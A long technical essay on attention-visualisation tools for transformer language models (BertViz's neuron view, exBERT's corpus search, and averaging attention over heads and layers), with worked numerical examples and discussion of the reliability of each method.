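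These descriptions of the three heads still come from looking at plots. Vig and colleagues show one example in the conference paper, and the longer version adds the ten examples with the largest total effects. The ranking is better supported because it is based on an average over all the sentences they kept.

Replacing the weights of ten heads, chosen one at a time by how much each added to the group's effect, had as much effect as replacing those of all 144. Many of the remaining heads reduce the effect, so part of what the ten contribute is cancelled when all the heads change together. In every version except the distilled one, the indirect effect through all the heads was larger than the direct effect, so the attention weights account for most of the pronoun's influence on these continuations. Other parts of the model, such as the vectors for "he" and "she" themselves, account for the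 rest.

The evidence is weaker for BERT, the model BertViz is named after. BERT fills in masked tokens and has no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, so Vig and colleagues tried six methods. The total effect for BERT-Large ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the method, and a few heads dominated with only some of the methods.

Other tests of gender bias have identified different heads, even in the small GPT-2. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) used 5,083 sentences such as "The nurse said that", which the model tends to continue with "she" or "he". The ten heads with the strongest effects were mostly in the final layers. Two other search methods also identified mainly late layers, and five heads appeared in the results of all three methods. Chintam and colleagues suggest that their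 results differ from the 2020 result because of the choice of sentences.

The interventions also differed. Chintam and colleagues replaced a head's entire output, which depends on the value vectors, whereas the 2020 study of Winobias replaced only the attention weights. When "man" takes the place of "nurse", the last word may attend to that position exactly as before and still receive a different vector. A head could then pass on gender information without any change in its plotted pattern.

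Later work has partly fulfilled the practical hope behind Vig's use case. Chintam and colleagues reduced GPT-2's measured gender bias by retraining only selected components, which damaged its general language ability less than retraining the whole model did. However, they selected those components by intervening on the model, not by looking at attention patterns.

### The current release

The current version of *BertViz* (Vig) is 1.4.1. It runs in Jupyter and Colab notebooks, and its head and model views support most models from the Hugging Face library that can return their attention weights. Both views can also display translation models, which Jones's viewer was built for, with a menu for encoder, decoder and cross attention.

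Vig gives no maximum input length, but his documentation describes BertViz as "designed for shorter inputs" and warns that it may run slowly with very long texts or very large models. In Colab, a long text can disconnect the session. He recommends loading only some of the layers, and the model view can also leave out heads. This keeps the browser responsive, but users then have to choose layers before seeing which ones look interesting, and the main purpose of the grid was to show them that.

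Users can also save a view as an HTML file. This could help with the problem of hand-picked examples, because a reader with the file instead of a screenshot can switch to the other heads and judge how unusual the chosen one is.

Vig warns in a separate section of the documentation, "Attention as 'explanation'?", that attention weights show one part of the model's architecture and do not necessarily explain its predictions directly. He recommends saliency methods for finding out how the input affects the output. These methods estimate how much each input token influences a prediction, and he names two tools that provide them, the Language Interpretability Toolkit and Ecco.

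## BertViz's neuron view and the search for causes inside a head

The head view and the model view both display attention weights that have already been computed. The neuron view, BertViz's third display, shows the numbers in the query and key vectors that produce those weights. *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* (Vig, 2019) introduced it that March as the "attention details view". The older plot showed which patterns BERT learns, and Vig wanted the new one to show how BERT forms them.

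### Five columns

The user chooses one head and selects an attending token on the left. From left to right, the view then shows:

1. the query of the selected token
2. the key of each attended token
3. the element-wise product q × k, which lists the separate products before the model adds them up
4. the dot product q · k
5. the attention weights, in a column headed "Softmax"

In the BERT and GPT-2 models that Vig used, each query and key has 64 numbers, so the scaling step divides by 8. Vig calls each of the 64 positions a neuron. The neuron view shows each number as a small cell, blue if positive and orange if negative, with more saturated colour for larger magnitudes.

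With the vectors from "the cat sat", the query of "sat" is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the remaining columns are:

| Attended token | Key | q × k | q · k | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0 | 0.09 |
| cat | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.67 |
| sat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |

Only the neuron view in BertViz has a column for the element-wise product. This column shows, for example, that the score of 0 for "the" comes from a blue cell and an orange cell that cancel out.

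The neuron view is also easy to misread. The second and fourth neurons make "sat" attend more to "cat" than to itself, even though the first neuron has the strongest colour in the row for "cat". The first neuron adds 2 to the scores of both words, and only differences between scores matter. An analyst has to compare the rows to see this.

Some strong colours come from values that don't affect the attention weights. BERT and GPT-2 add a fixed vector, called a bias, to every key. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that this bias cannot change the weights, because it shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount. If the bias in the example were (5, 0, 0, 0), the first product in every row would go up by 10 and dominate the display, but the weights would stay at 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

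### Fading attention in GPT-2

Vig first tried the view on BERT. In a head that attends mostly to [SEP], a small set of neurons had large values in the keys of both [SEP] markers and matching values in the queries. In another head, which spreads attention over the selected token's own sentence, two to four neurons dominated. Their query-key products were high for tokens in the same sentence and strongly negative for tokens in the other one. A head that attends to the next word used many neurons, and different ones at different positions. Vig attributes this to the head having to single out one of 512 possible positions, which would be difficult with only a few neurons.

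Vig's best-known example is head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2, where attention fades with distance from the attending token, except for the first token, which attracts null attention. He concluded from the neuron view that the attention weights are largely independent of the words, because nearly all the query vectors look alike. He also concluded that a small number of neurons produce the fading, because their query-key products fall steadily as the distance grows. He suggested that changing these neurons could control how fast attention fades, with a slower rate for scientific texts and a faster one for children's stories, but he didn't test this.

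Similar queries alone don't establish the first conclusion, because the keys could still depend on the words. If all the queries were identical, each token would get the same score from every token that attended to it. Attention could then fade with distance only if later tokens had higher scores, since GPT-2's mask makes the latest available tokens also the nearest. Such a head would respond to how late a token comes in the text, and a word with an unusual key could still interrupt the fading.

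A better test is to run many sentences through the model and check whether the pattern changes. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did this for GPT-2 with a measure they call attention variability:

variability = sum of |weight − average weight for the same two positions| / (2 × sum of weights)

The measure sums over all token pairs in all sentences. A head whose attention depends only on position scores close to 0. Vig and Belinkov used the first ten tokens of each Wikipedia sentence and excluded attention to the first token. One head that attends to the previous token scored 0.004. Many heads in the initial layers followed position, which makes Vig's first conclusion about a head in layer 1 plausible. The measure needs only attention weights, so an analyst could compute it without the neuron view.

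### The same scores from different neurons

The second conclusion has a deeper problem. Take any invertible matrix S, multiply every query by it, and multiply every key by its inverse transpose, written S⁻ᵀ. The two changes cancel in the dot product:

(S q) · (S⁻ᵀ k) = qᵀ Sᵀ S⁻ᵀ k = q · k

Anyone can build this change into a model by multiplying its query and key matrices, and any biases, in the same way. The new model has different queries and keys but the same scores, attention weights and output for every text.

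For the example, one such change is:

new query = (q₁/2, q₂ − q₁/2, q₃, q₄ − q₁/2)

new key = (2k₁ + k₂ + k₄, k₂, k₃, k₄)

The query of "sat" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and its products change as follows:

| Attended token | Old q × k | New key | New q × k | q · k, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (4, 1, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
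| sat | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |

In the old model, the second and fourth neurons put "cat" ahead of "sat" and the first made no difference, whereas in the new model the first neuron alone puts "cat" ahead. The two models have identical attention patterns, including the rows where "the" and "cat" are the attending tokens.

The neurons in a transformer's other layers don't have this freedom. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains that those layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a similar argument allows only a change in the neurons' order. There is no such function between a query and a key, so the word "neuron" suggests more independence than these 64 positions have.

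Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that its neurons are facts about the model people actually use. They argue, however, that these facts are specific to those weights and the procedure that produced them. Researchers who want to claim more should show that the result is stable across training runs.

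Morrow's experiments suggest that training is not very sensitive to the coordinates either. He trained a small language model on Shakespeare and, every 200 steps, replaced each head's query and key matrices with an equivalent pair. The final loss was about the same as without the replacements.

Much of Vig's analysis still holds, although the neurons he marked are not special to the function the head performs. The products in the third column add up to the score that this GPT-2 computes, and changing the marked neurons would change how attention fades in this model. The number of independent directions involved also doesn't depend on the coordinates. If three directions are enough to produce the fading, three will be enough in every equivalent model, but they may be spread over all 64 neurons.

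### Rotary position embeddings

BERT and GPT-2 represent position by adding a vector to each token at the input, which puts no restriction on S. Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE divides the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed, and the score depends on the distance between the two tokens.

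A change of coordinates now has to preserve the scores at all distances. Yao and colleagues find that one can then only rotate and rescale the two numbers within each pair, applying the inverse rescaling on the other side of the dot product. For vectors of 64 numbers, this reduces the adjustable numbers from 4,096 (64²) to 64.

The restriction makes pairs more meaningful than single neurons, because the sum of a pair's two contributions is fixed even though the split between them is still arbitrary. A neuron view for a RoPE model could therefore show 32 sums per score that no change of coordinates would alter. Key lengths and the angles between keys would still be unreliable, because the rescaling can differ from pair to pair.

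RoPE also makes it possible to answer Vig's question about position and content directly from a head's weights alone. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how much the combined query and key matrices change as the distance between tokens grows. The result does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A value of 0 means that distance cannot affect the head's scores over the sampled distances, while a high value means only that it could.

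BertViz can't display any of this, because its neuron view doesn't support RoPE models. The view needs queries and keys, but the Hugging Face library, which supplies the attention weights for the other two views, doesn't return them. Vig had to modify the models' code to get them, and according to the *BertViz* documentation he has done so only for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, whose modified versions are included with the tool. None of the three uses RoPE, so the neuron view covers only models in which the choice of neurons is least constrained.

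### From neurons to features

More recent work looks for causes in the vectors from which a head computes its queries and keys. Apart from the division by √d and any biases, the score is

score = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors of the attending and attended tokens, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Changing the coordinates with S leaves the product W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged, so any explanation in terms of this product and the two token vectors avoids the problem with neurons.

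Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the token vectors with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to approximate a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it according to the texts in which it is active. Suppose the attending token's vector is 2a + b and the attended token's vector is c + 3d, where a, b, c and d are features. Multiplying out gives

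score = 2⟨a, c⟩ + 6⟨a, d⟩ + ⟨b, c⟩ + 3⟨b, d⟩

where ⟨a, c⟩ stands for aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K c. In a real model there are also terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Together they add up to the score, like the products in the neuron view, but each main term now has a readable label on both sides.

Kamath and colleagues examined how pairs of features affected attention scores in Claude Haiku 3.5 as it answered whether a banana is yellow. In one group of heads, the interaction between "yellow" and "banana" features raised the score, while that between "red" and "banana" lowered it. A second group did the reverse. The researchers then weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

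This is stronger evidence than a coloured column, because it tests the proposed cause. However, the method explains only individual scores, while a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of those matter. A second limitation is that with RoPE, position affects the score without being part of the token vectors. Luger and colleagues still included feature attributions of this kind in HeadVis, along with projections onto a head's main components.

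### A worked case: which box is the jam in?

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, manage without a learned dictionary. Their method starts with a property that the researcher suspects a head of matching, and has four steps:

1. Collect queries together with two sets of keys, one in which the property matches the query and one in which it doesn't. Everything else should stay the same.
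2. For each query and key, multiply every number in the query by every number in the key. This gives a table, and averaging the tables within each set gives two matrices.
3. Subtract the second matrix from the first, so that whatever the two sets have in common cancels out.
4. Apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the difference into components, each with one direction for queries and one for keys. The number of components needed to capture 99 percent of the difference (measured by its squared entries) is the property's rank.

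Lee and colleagues ran one of their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts listed nine objects and their boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and ended with a question about which box held one of them. A head could find the right box through the object's place in the list ("the second one") or through the object itself ("jam"). They looked for both properties in heads that attended to the correct box.

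The component for the place in the list usually had rank 2 or 3, and the component for the object's identity had rank 9 or 10. The queries and keys in this model have 128 dimensions, so both components occupy a small part of the space. To check that the heads use these components, the researchers swapped them between the key of the correct box and the key of another box. Swapping either component moved some attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random components of the same rank had almost no effect.

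Lee and colleagues use the same components to split an attention score. They divide the query into a part for the place in the list, a part for the object and a remainder, and take the dot product of each part with the key. The three results add up to the full score. In the head they show, the object contributed more than the place in the list, and part of the score remained unexplained. Some contributions favoured the wrong boxes, which would be hard to notice in a plot of the final weights.

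Lee and colleagues' method requires a researcher to know what to look for in advance, whereas the neuron view requires no hypothesis. The method's last step also depends on the coordinates, because it splits the query into parts at right angles to each other, and the rescaling that RoPE permits does not preserve right angles. An equivalent version of Llama could therefore divide the same score differently between the object, its place in the list and the remainder.

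## exBERT and its search for similar contexts, 2019 to 2020

A line in an attention plot ends at a printed word, but the head draws on the vector at that position, and the plot does not show what that vector contains. Ben Hoover and Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research and Sebastian Gehrmann of Harvard built exBERT to explore these vectors. They first described it in October 2019 and presented a revised version at the ACL conference in July 2020. In both papers, they warn that analysts can go wrong by interpreting attention without understanding the vectors attended to, or by relying on attention alone as an explanation.

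Vectors of several hundred numbers are hard to read directly, as the neuron view shows. exBERT instead searches an annotated text collection for words with similar vectors and displays each word in its sentence. Strobelt had used the same idea in earlier tools for recurrent networks.

### The attention view

exBERT's plot owes something to BertViz, which Hoover and colleagues name as an inspiration. It prints the text in two columns and joins them with curved lines, with the attending tokens on the left. The user picks a layer and any set of its heads. Where BertViz would draw three heads as separate lines in three colours, exBERT combines their weights and draws one set of lines. The papers write 4-[1,3,9] for the combined attention of heads 1, 3 and 9 in layer 4.

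Merged lines don't show which head is responsible for a connection, so exBERT adds a blue matrix beside each column of text, with a row for each token and a column for each head. The left matrix shows the attention going out of each token in each head, and the right matrix shows the attention coming in. A user can find the heads that attend to a certain word by reading along one row instead of switching heads on and off.

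Pointing at a token hides all lines except its own, and clicking the token keeps those lines displayed. Unlike BertViz, exBERT also shows the model's most probable predictions for the token. BERT's predictions are for that position, while GPT-2's are for the next one. An analyst can therefore compare the model's attention with its predictions.

With BERT and similar models, users can also mask a word, which replaces it with the token [MASK]. BERT learned to predict masked words during training. The [MASK] token starts with the same vector whatever word it replaces, so any information its vector later contains about the missing word must come from the rest of the sentence.

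A switch hides the other special tokens. exBERT treats every input as a single sequence, so it has no equivalent of BertViz's filter for attention between two sentences.

### Corpus search step by step

The search needs a reference corpus, which someone has to prepare for each model. Hoover and colleagues used *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and part of Wikipedia. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the corpus into sentences and label each word with spaCy, a language-processing library. The labels include the part of speech, the word's grammatical role (such as direct object) and whether it belongs to a name. If the model's tokenizer splits a word, every piece gets the whole word's labels.
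2. Run the model on the corpus and store each token's vector at every layer. exBERT's papers call this vector the token embedding.
3. Take the vector of the token that the user selected, at the selected layer.
4. Rank the corpus tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors at the same layer to the selected one. exBERT uses faiss, a library for fast searches through large sets of vectors.
5. Show the 50 most similar tokens in their sentences, with histograms of their labels.

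Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths:

cosine similarity = u · v / (length of u × length of v)

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

One histogram counts the labels of the matched tokens, and another counts the labels of the tokens that the matches attend to most strongly. If a user selects a masked word and most matches are verbs that attend to their direct objects, the histograms show both facts without further searching. For GPT-2 and similar models, exBERT instead summarises the token after each match, because these models use a token's vector to predict the next token.

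Preparing a corpus for exBERT's search takes a lot of disk space. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, the token embeddings and head outputs take about 74 kilobytes per corpus token, or 7.4 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, and exBERT also stores the attention weights. Hugging Face hosts a lighter version that offers the attention view for many common models but leaves out the corpus search.

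### Searching by head

A token embedding combines information from all heads and all previous layers. To search by individual heads, Hoover and colleagues defined the context embedding. For each head, they take its output for the token (the weighted sum of value vectors) and divide it by its own length, so that the result has length 1. They then join the results of all the layer's heads end to end:

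context embedding = (h₁ / length of h₁, h₂ / length of h₂, …, hₙ / length of hₙ)

When the user selects only some heads, exBERT replaces the entries of the others with zeros in the query, while the stored corpus vectors stay complete. The zeros remove the unselected heads from the dot product. If the user has selected k of n heads, the similarity becomes

similarity = sum of the selected heads' cosine similarities / √(k × n)

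The denominator is the same for every corpus token, so exBERT ranks tokens by the average cosine similarity of the selected heads. Similarity scores from different head selections are not comparable, because a perfect match scores only 0.29 when one head out of 12 is selected.

Normalising gives every selected head equal influence on the ranking, but it discards how much each head actually contributes. This invented example has two heads with two numbers each, and both are selected:

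| Token | Output of head 1 | Output of head 2 | Similarity to query, normalised | Similarity to query, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (3, 4) | (0.05, 0) | – | – |
| Corpus token A | (6, 8) | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Corpus token B | (4, −3) | (5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.01 |

For the query token, head 2's output is only a hundredth as long as head 1's. Token A matches the query in head 1, and token B matches it in head 2. After normalising, A and B tie, although head 2 adds almost nothing to the query token.

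Something like this probably happens in BERT. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the vectors that heads add up, and found that the vectors for [SEP] tend to be short where the attention weights on it are high. A head that attends mostly to [SEP] can therefore contribute little despite the large weight. The paper measured the vectors after one more matrix multiplication, which exBERT's context embedding leaves out, so the lengths are not identical. Normalising scales such a weak output to the same length as any other. The search then returns 50 words with grammatical labels, even if all they have in common is that the head contributed little.

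Searching by head also compares the head's outputs rather than its attention patterns. Two tokens can both put all their attention weight on the next word and still be poor matches if the next words have different value vectors. Conversely, a head may attend to different positions in two sentences and extract much the same information from them.

### The masked verb

The main BERT example is "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", with "escape" masked. In the first layer, the nearest neighbours of the mask's vector are mostly punctuation and determiners such as "the". Hoover and colleagues conclude that the vector contains no meaningful linguistic information yet. At layer 6 the search still doesn't connect the mask with verbs, but by layer 9 it clearly does. When they search with the outputs of all heads together, verbs dominate the results several layers earlier.

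The 2019 paper is compatible with this account, despite the different layer numbers. It reports that the mask's vector matches verbs at layer 6, but it counts layers from 0, so its layer 6 is layer 7 in the 2020 paper. It also reports that the neighbours in later layers shift between verbs and prepositions before settling on verbs.

By layer 6, information about verbs may be present in both the mask's vector and the head outputs, but be easier to find in the head outputs. A transformer layer adds its results to the vector a token already has, so the mask's vector in layer 6 still includes much of what it contained in earlier layers. The context embedding leaves out this older material. This explanation is simpler than concluding that the heads recognise a verb before the token's vector contains that information.

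Cosine similarity also calls for caution because a few of a vector's numbers can dominate it, as Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite*. Suppose the query is (10, 1, 0), token A is (10, 0, 1) and token B is (2, 1, 0). A's similarity to the query is 0.99 and B's is 0.93, so A ranks higher. Without the first number in each vector, A's similarity drops to 0 and B's rises to 1.

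In BERT, one of the 768 numbers accounted for 79 percent of the average cosine similarity at layer 6 and 74 percent at layer 9. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed that number, the remaining 767 explained 34 percent of the variation in the original similarities at layer 6 and 22 percent at layer 9. Across the models they tested, the dominant numbers responded particularly to full stops and to the first position in the text, and affected the models' predictions much less than the similarities.

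These figures come from randomly chosen pairs of tokens, and the 50 nearest neighbours of one token may behave differently. Still, the change from layer 6 to layer 9 could partly reflect how exBERT measures similarity. This would be easy to check by standardising the vectors (subtracting each dimension's mean over the corpus and dividing by its standard deviation) and repeating the search. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising usually brought similarities closer to human judgements, though not in BERT's early layers. Neither exBERT paper describes standardising the vectors.

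In the 2019 paper, Hoover and colleagues also use this example to look for the heads that connect "escape" with its direct object, "din". With all heads selected in layer 5 (counting from 0), 18 of the 50 matches attended most to a direct object. No single head produced the pattern. They then selected the six heads with the most attention to "din", but these mostly found objects of prepositions. Heads 6 and 9 together found direct objects, but also determiners.

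The exBERT paper infers that BERT detects direct objects through a combination of heads. This may be right, but a layer with 12 heads has 4,095 possible combinations to select, and someone who tries enough of them is likely to find one with the expected histogram. Trying the same selection, heads 6 and 9, on new sentences would be a much stronger test.

Other searches were more useful for correcting what the attention lines suggest. In GPT-2, several heads seem to recognise auxiliaries, a label that spaCy also gives to the "to" in "to escape". The search showed that the heads in earlier layers also matched "to" as a preposition, even directly before a verb. Hoover and colleagues suggest that these heads respond mainly to the word "to" itself, not to its role in the sentence. A plot of one sentence could not have shown whether the heads were responding to the word or to its role.

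The corpus's labels limit what a search can establish. In one BERT head, "she" and "her" both attend strongly to "Kim", suggesting that the head links pronouns to the people they refer to. The corpus does not label these links, so exBERT could not count them and could only show that the head matched pronouns with names more than with words like "woman" or "mother".

### "Nurse", "doctor" and attention that stays the same

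BertViz's gender example has a counterpart in exBERT, with a different outcome. The sentence is "The man visited the nurse and told him to attend to his patients." Hoover and colleagues selected "told" and read off GPT-2's predictions for the next word, then replaced "nurse" with "doctor":

| Noun | Probability of "her" | Probability of "him" |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 90% | 6% |
| doctor | 18% | 68% |

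"Her" is 15 times as likely as "him" after "nurse", but "him" is almost four times as likely as "her" after "doctor". The noun must cause this change, since the two sentences are otherwise identical. However, the attention patterns in the last three layers look almost the same for both sentences.

As in the earlier case of "man" and "nurse", a head can pass on different vectors with the same weights. Suppose "told" gives the noun a weight of 0.4 in both sentences, and the value vector is (1, 0) for "nurse" and (0, 1) for "doctor". The head then adds (0.4, 0) for "nurse" and (0, 0.4) for "doctor". Later steps can turn this difference into different pronouns, but the plotted line is equally strong in both sentences.

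Vig and colleagues found evidence that some of the bias is already in the vector of the profession word. Besides their attention experiments, they changed individual numbers in that vector, using prompts such as "The nurse said that". The strongest effects came from the first layer and from the word embeddings, which are the vectors tokens have before that layer. In these prompts, much of the association between "nurse" and "she" therefore seems to exist before most heads are applied.

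BertViz's example showed a change in attention, but its text already contained the pronoun. "She" and "He" have different queries, so they can attend differently to the same two nouns. In exBERT's example, the model has yet to predict the pronoun. The attending token is "told" in both sentences, and only an attended token changes. That token's key could alter the attention weights, but the prediction can be biased even if the weights stay the same.

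An analyst looking for bias by comparing attention plots would have missed a large one here. However, Hoover and colleagues judged the similarity by eye and reported only the last three layers, while the heads with the largest effects in the Winobias experiments were in layers 4 and 5. Their observation is therefore compatible with a small but important shift in an earlier layer.

Plots are more promising when the text contains an explicit clue to someone's gender. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that certain heads in translation models consistently attend to such clues. In one head, average attention to feminine clues rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, a version with further training, and to 0.19 in TowerInstruct, which was also trained to follow instructions. But stronger attention to the clues did not guarantee a less biased translation, since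 the models' preference for masculine forms declined markedly only in TowerInstruct, after most of the increase in attention had occurred.

Newer language models also associate occupations with pronouns, but the associations vary by model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), eight of ten models rank "he" first for "accountant", one ranks "she" first and one "they". For "cashier", five rank "he" first, four "she" and one "they". A user could see such differences in the predictions that exBERT shows on hover, without having to infer them from attention.

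### From neighbours to meaning

Corpus search relies on the assumption that words with similar vectors show what a vector represents. The histograms count the labels of these words but don't show how common each label is in the corpus. Suppose 20 percent of the corpus tokens are nouns and 1 percent are auxiliaries, and a search returns 15 nouns and 5 auxiliaries among its 50 matches. Nouns have the taller bar, but they are only 1.5 times as frequent as in the corpus, while auxiliaries are ten times as frequent, so an analyst who reads only the tallest bar would draw the wrong conclusion. The punctuation and determiners around the mask in the first layer may appear largely because they are so common in the corpus.

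Fifty matches are also a small sample. If they had been drawn at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of direct objects, 18 out of 50, would run from about 23 to 49 percent. But the matches are the closest neighbours of one token in one sentence, and some may come from nearly identical phrases, so they provide little evidence of how the head treats other words.

A search in the 2019 paper shows how easily a feature of the example sentence can be mistaken for something the head has learned. Head 2-0 attends to the next word, and did so in all 50 matches for "of" in "the din of her city". Most matches were prepositions, and the next word was often a possessive such as "her" or "its". Hoover and colleagues concluded that the head had learned to detect prepositions followed by possessives.

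But a head that puts nearly all its weight on the next word has an output close to that word's value vector. In this sentence, the word after "of" is "her", so the search will favour tokens that come before words like "her", and many of these are prepositions. A head that copied the next word regardless of grammar would produce similar histograms. Searching for "of" in "the din of the city" would show whether the possessives appear because of the head's behaviour or because "her" follows "of" in this sentence.

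The corpus matters as much as the query. A children's novel from 1900 has no computer code and few legal terms, so the 50 neighbours returned for a vector that represents either will all be irrelevant. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a similar problem with a sparse autoencoder feature, for which Neuronpedia offered 45 example texts, mostly centred on the word "the". A scan of the model's whole vocabulary found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the examples. These tokens, together with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, suggested that the feature responds to expressions of location.

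*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes a related problem. The activations of individual neurons in BERT, and linear combinations of activations, can appear to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complicated.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to common datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences. In a narrow dataset, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly may share a topic because the dataset contains few other texts that would activate it. The finding concerns neurons and their combinations, not exBERT's searches by token or head, but exBERT similarly presents the closest matches from one corpus for the user to name what they have in common.

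More recent work suggests that analysts who choose features by how well they can be explained may choose different ones when they use another corpus, even a similar one. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe sparse autoencoder features from example texts and another predict the features' activations from the descriptions. They then compared the ten best-explained features on the Pile and on C4, two large collections of general text. The overlap was only 0.68 times what chance would produce. Different random draws from the same collection also produced rankings with little or no reliable overlap. The wording of the descriptions stayed similar throughout, so the instability is mainly in which features appear easy to explain.

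Retrieval can still be useful. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a language-model agent a tool for searching 26 million stored vectors from about 3,900 documents. Their system, HARP, subtracts the average vector, removes the directions that dominate similarity, and can filter out function words and punctuation. To test a suspected concept, HARP builds a direction for it, removes that direction from the vector and searches again. It accepts the concept only if the matching theme disappears from the results. HARP identified concepts better than sparse autoencoders and models trained to describe vectors did.

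HARP still depended on its corpus. When Balasubramanian and Feizi tested it on summaries of US bills, the stored documents contained so little legal text that no nearby vector captured the subject. Adding a small set of legal documents solved the problem. They knew what was missing because they had the bills and human-written descriptions, but an exBERT user with an unfamiliar vector has no such reference.

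In 2019, Hoover and colleagues presented exBERT as a tool that could help explain what each attention head has learned. They were more careful in the 2020 paper, where they acknowledged that statistics on a few neighbours of one token don't necessarily reveal a head's general behaviour. They recommended the tool for forming hypotheses that researchers can later test statistically on a larger scale. This is a reasonable defence, and the reading of head 2-0 would be a good candidate for such a test, which would involve a count over every preposition in a corpus, separating those that precede a possessive from those that don't.

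## What averaging over heads and layers hides

exBERT merges the heads that a user selects into one set of lines. Many later tools merge all the heads in a layer, or in the whole model, usually by taking the mean of their attention weights. This turns hundreds of patterns into one readable picture, but the strongest connection in a layer can almost vanish from it.

### One specialised head among twelve

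Suppose a layer has 12 heads, as in the smaller BERT, and an analyst wants to know what a verb attends to. One head gives the verb's object a weight of 0.96 and [SEP] a weight of 0.01. The other eleven are idle on this verb, and each gives [SEP] 0.90 and the object 0.005. The means are

object: (0.96 + 11 × 0.005) / 12 = 0.085

[SEP]: (0.01 + 11 × 0.90) / 12 = 0.826

If opacity equals the mean weight, the line to [SEP] is almost solid and the line to the object is hardly visible. The layer seems to ignore the object, although one of its heads attends to almost nothing else. (Jones's resting plot has the same weakness, because it divides every opacity by the number of heads.)

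The object may not even have the highest mean attention among the ordinary words. Each idle head has 0.095 of its attention left after [SEP] and the object. If all eleven put that remainder on the verb itself, the verb's mean is at least 0.087, slightly above the object's.

Hiding [SEP] helps, but the result depends on the order of the steps. If a viewer averages the heads, removes [SEP] and then rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the object's weight is 0.49. If it removes [SEP] and rescales within each head before averaging, the object's weight is only 0.13, because the small remaining weights in each of the eleven idle heads are scaled up to count as much as the specialised head's.

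The mean also doesn't correspond to anything the transformer computes. Each head applies its weights to its own value vectors, and the layer then combines the results:

layer's output for a token = sum over all heads and attended tokens of (attention weight × vector that the head passes on)

Averaging the weights loses information because each head has its own value matrix and so passes on a different vector from the same token. The specialised head's vector for the object enters the sum with a weight of 0.96, not the mean of 0.085. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced multiple heads to avoid this kind of averaging, which a mean plot brings back.

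### Mean, sum and maximum

A viewer can also merge heads by taking the sum or the maximum of their attention weights. We can compare the layer described above, layer A, with a layer B in which each of the 12 heads gives the object a weight of 0.085 and [SEP] a weight of 0.826.

| Summary | Object, layer A | [SEP], layer A | Object, layer B | [SEP], layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.085 | 0.83 | 0.085 | 0.83 |
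| Sum | 1.02 | 9.91 | 1.02 | 9.91 |
| Maximum | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.085 | 0.83 |

The sum is 12 times the mean, so it doesn't distinguish the layers either. Opacity can't exceed 1, so a viewer that used the sum directly as opacity would draw both lines as solid.

The maximum separates the two layers, but it would be 0.96 whether one head or all twelve attended to the object. The maxima in a row can also add up to far more than 1, because they come from different heads. In addition, the maximum rises with the number of heads. If each head independently had a 5 percent chance of giving a given pair of tokens a high weight, the maximum for that pair would be high 46 percent of the time with 12 heads and 99.9 percent of the time with 144. A plot of the maximum over a whole model therefore tends to fill with strong lines.

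Merging layers as well adds another choice. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025), which summarises attention between words and parts of an image, lists the four combinations of mean and maximum. Suppose a model consists of layer A and another layer in which every head gives the object 0.005:

| Over the heads | Over the layers | Result for the object |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 0.045 |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.085 |
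| Maximum | Mean | 0.48 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0.96 |

The largest result is more than 20 times the smallest, so a caption that only mentions "aggregated attention" tells the reader very little.

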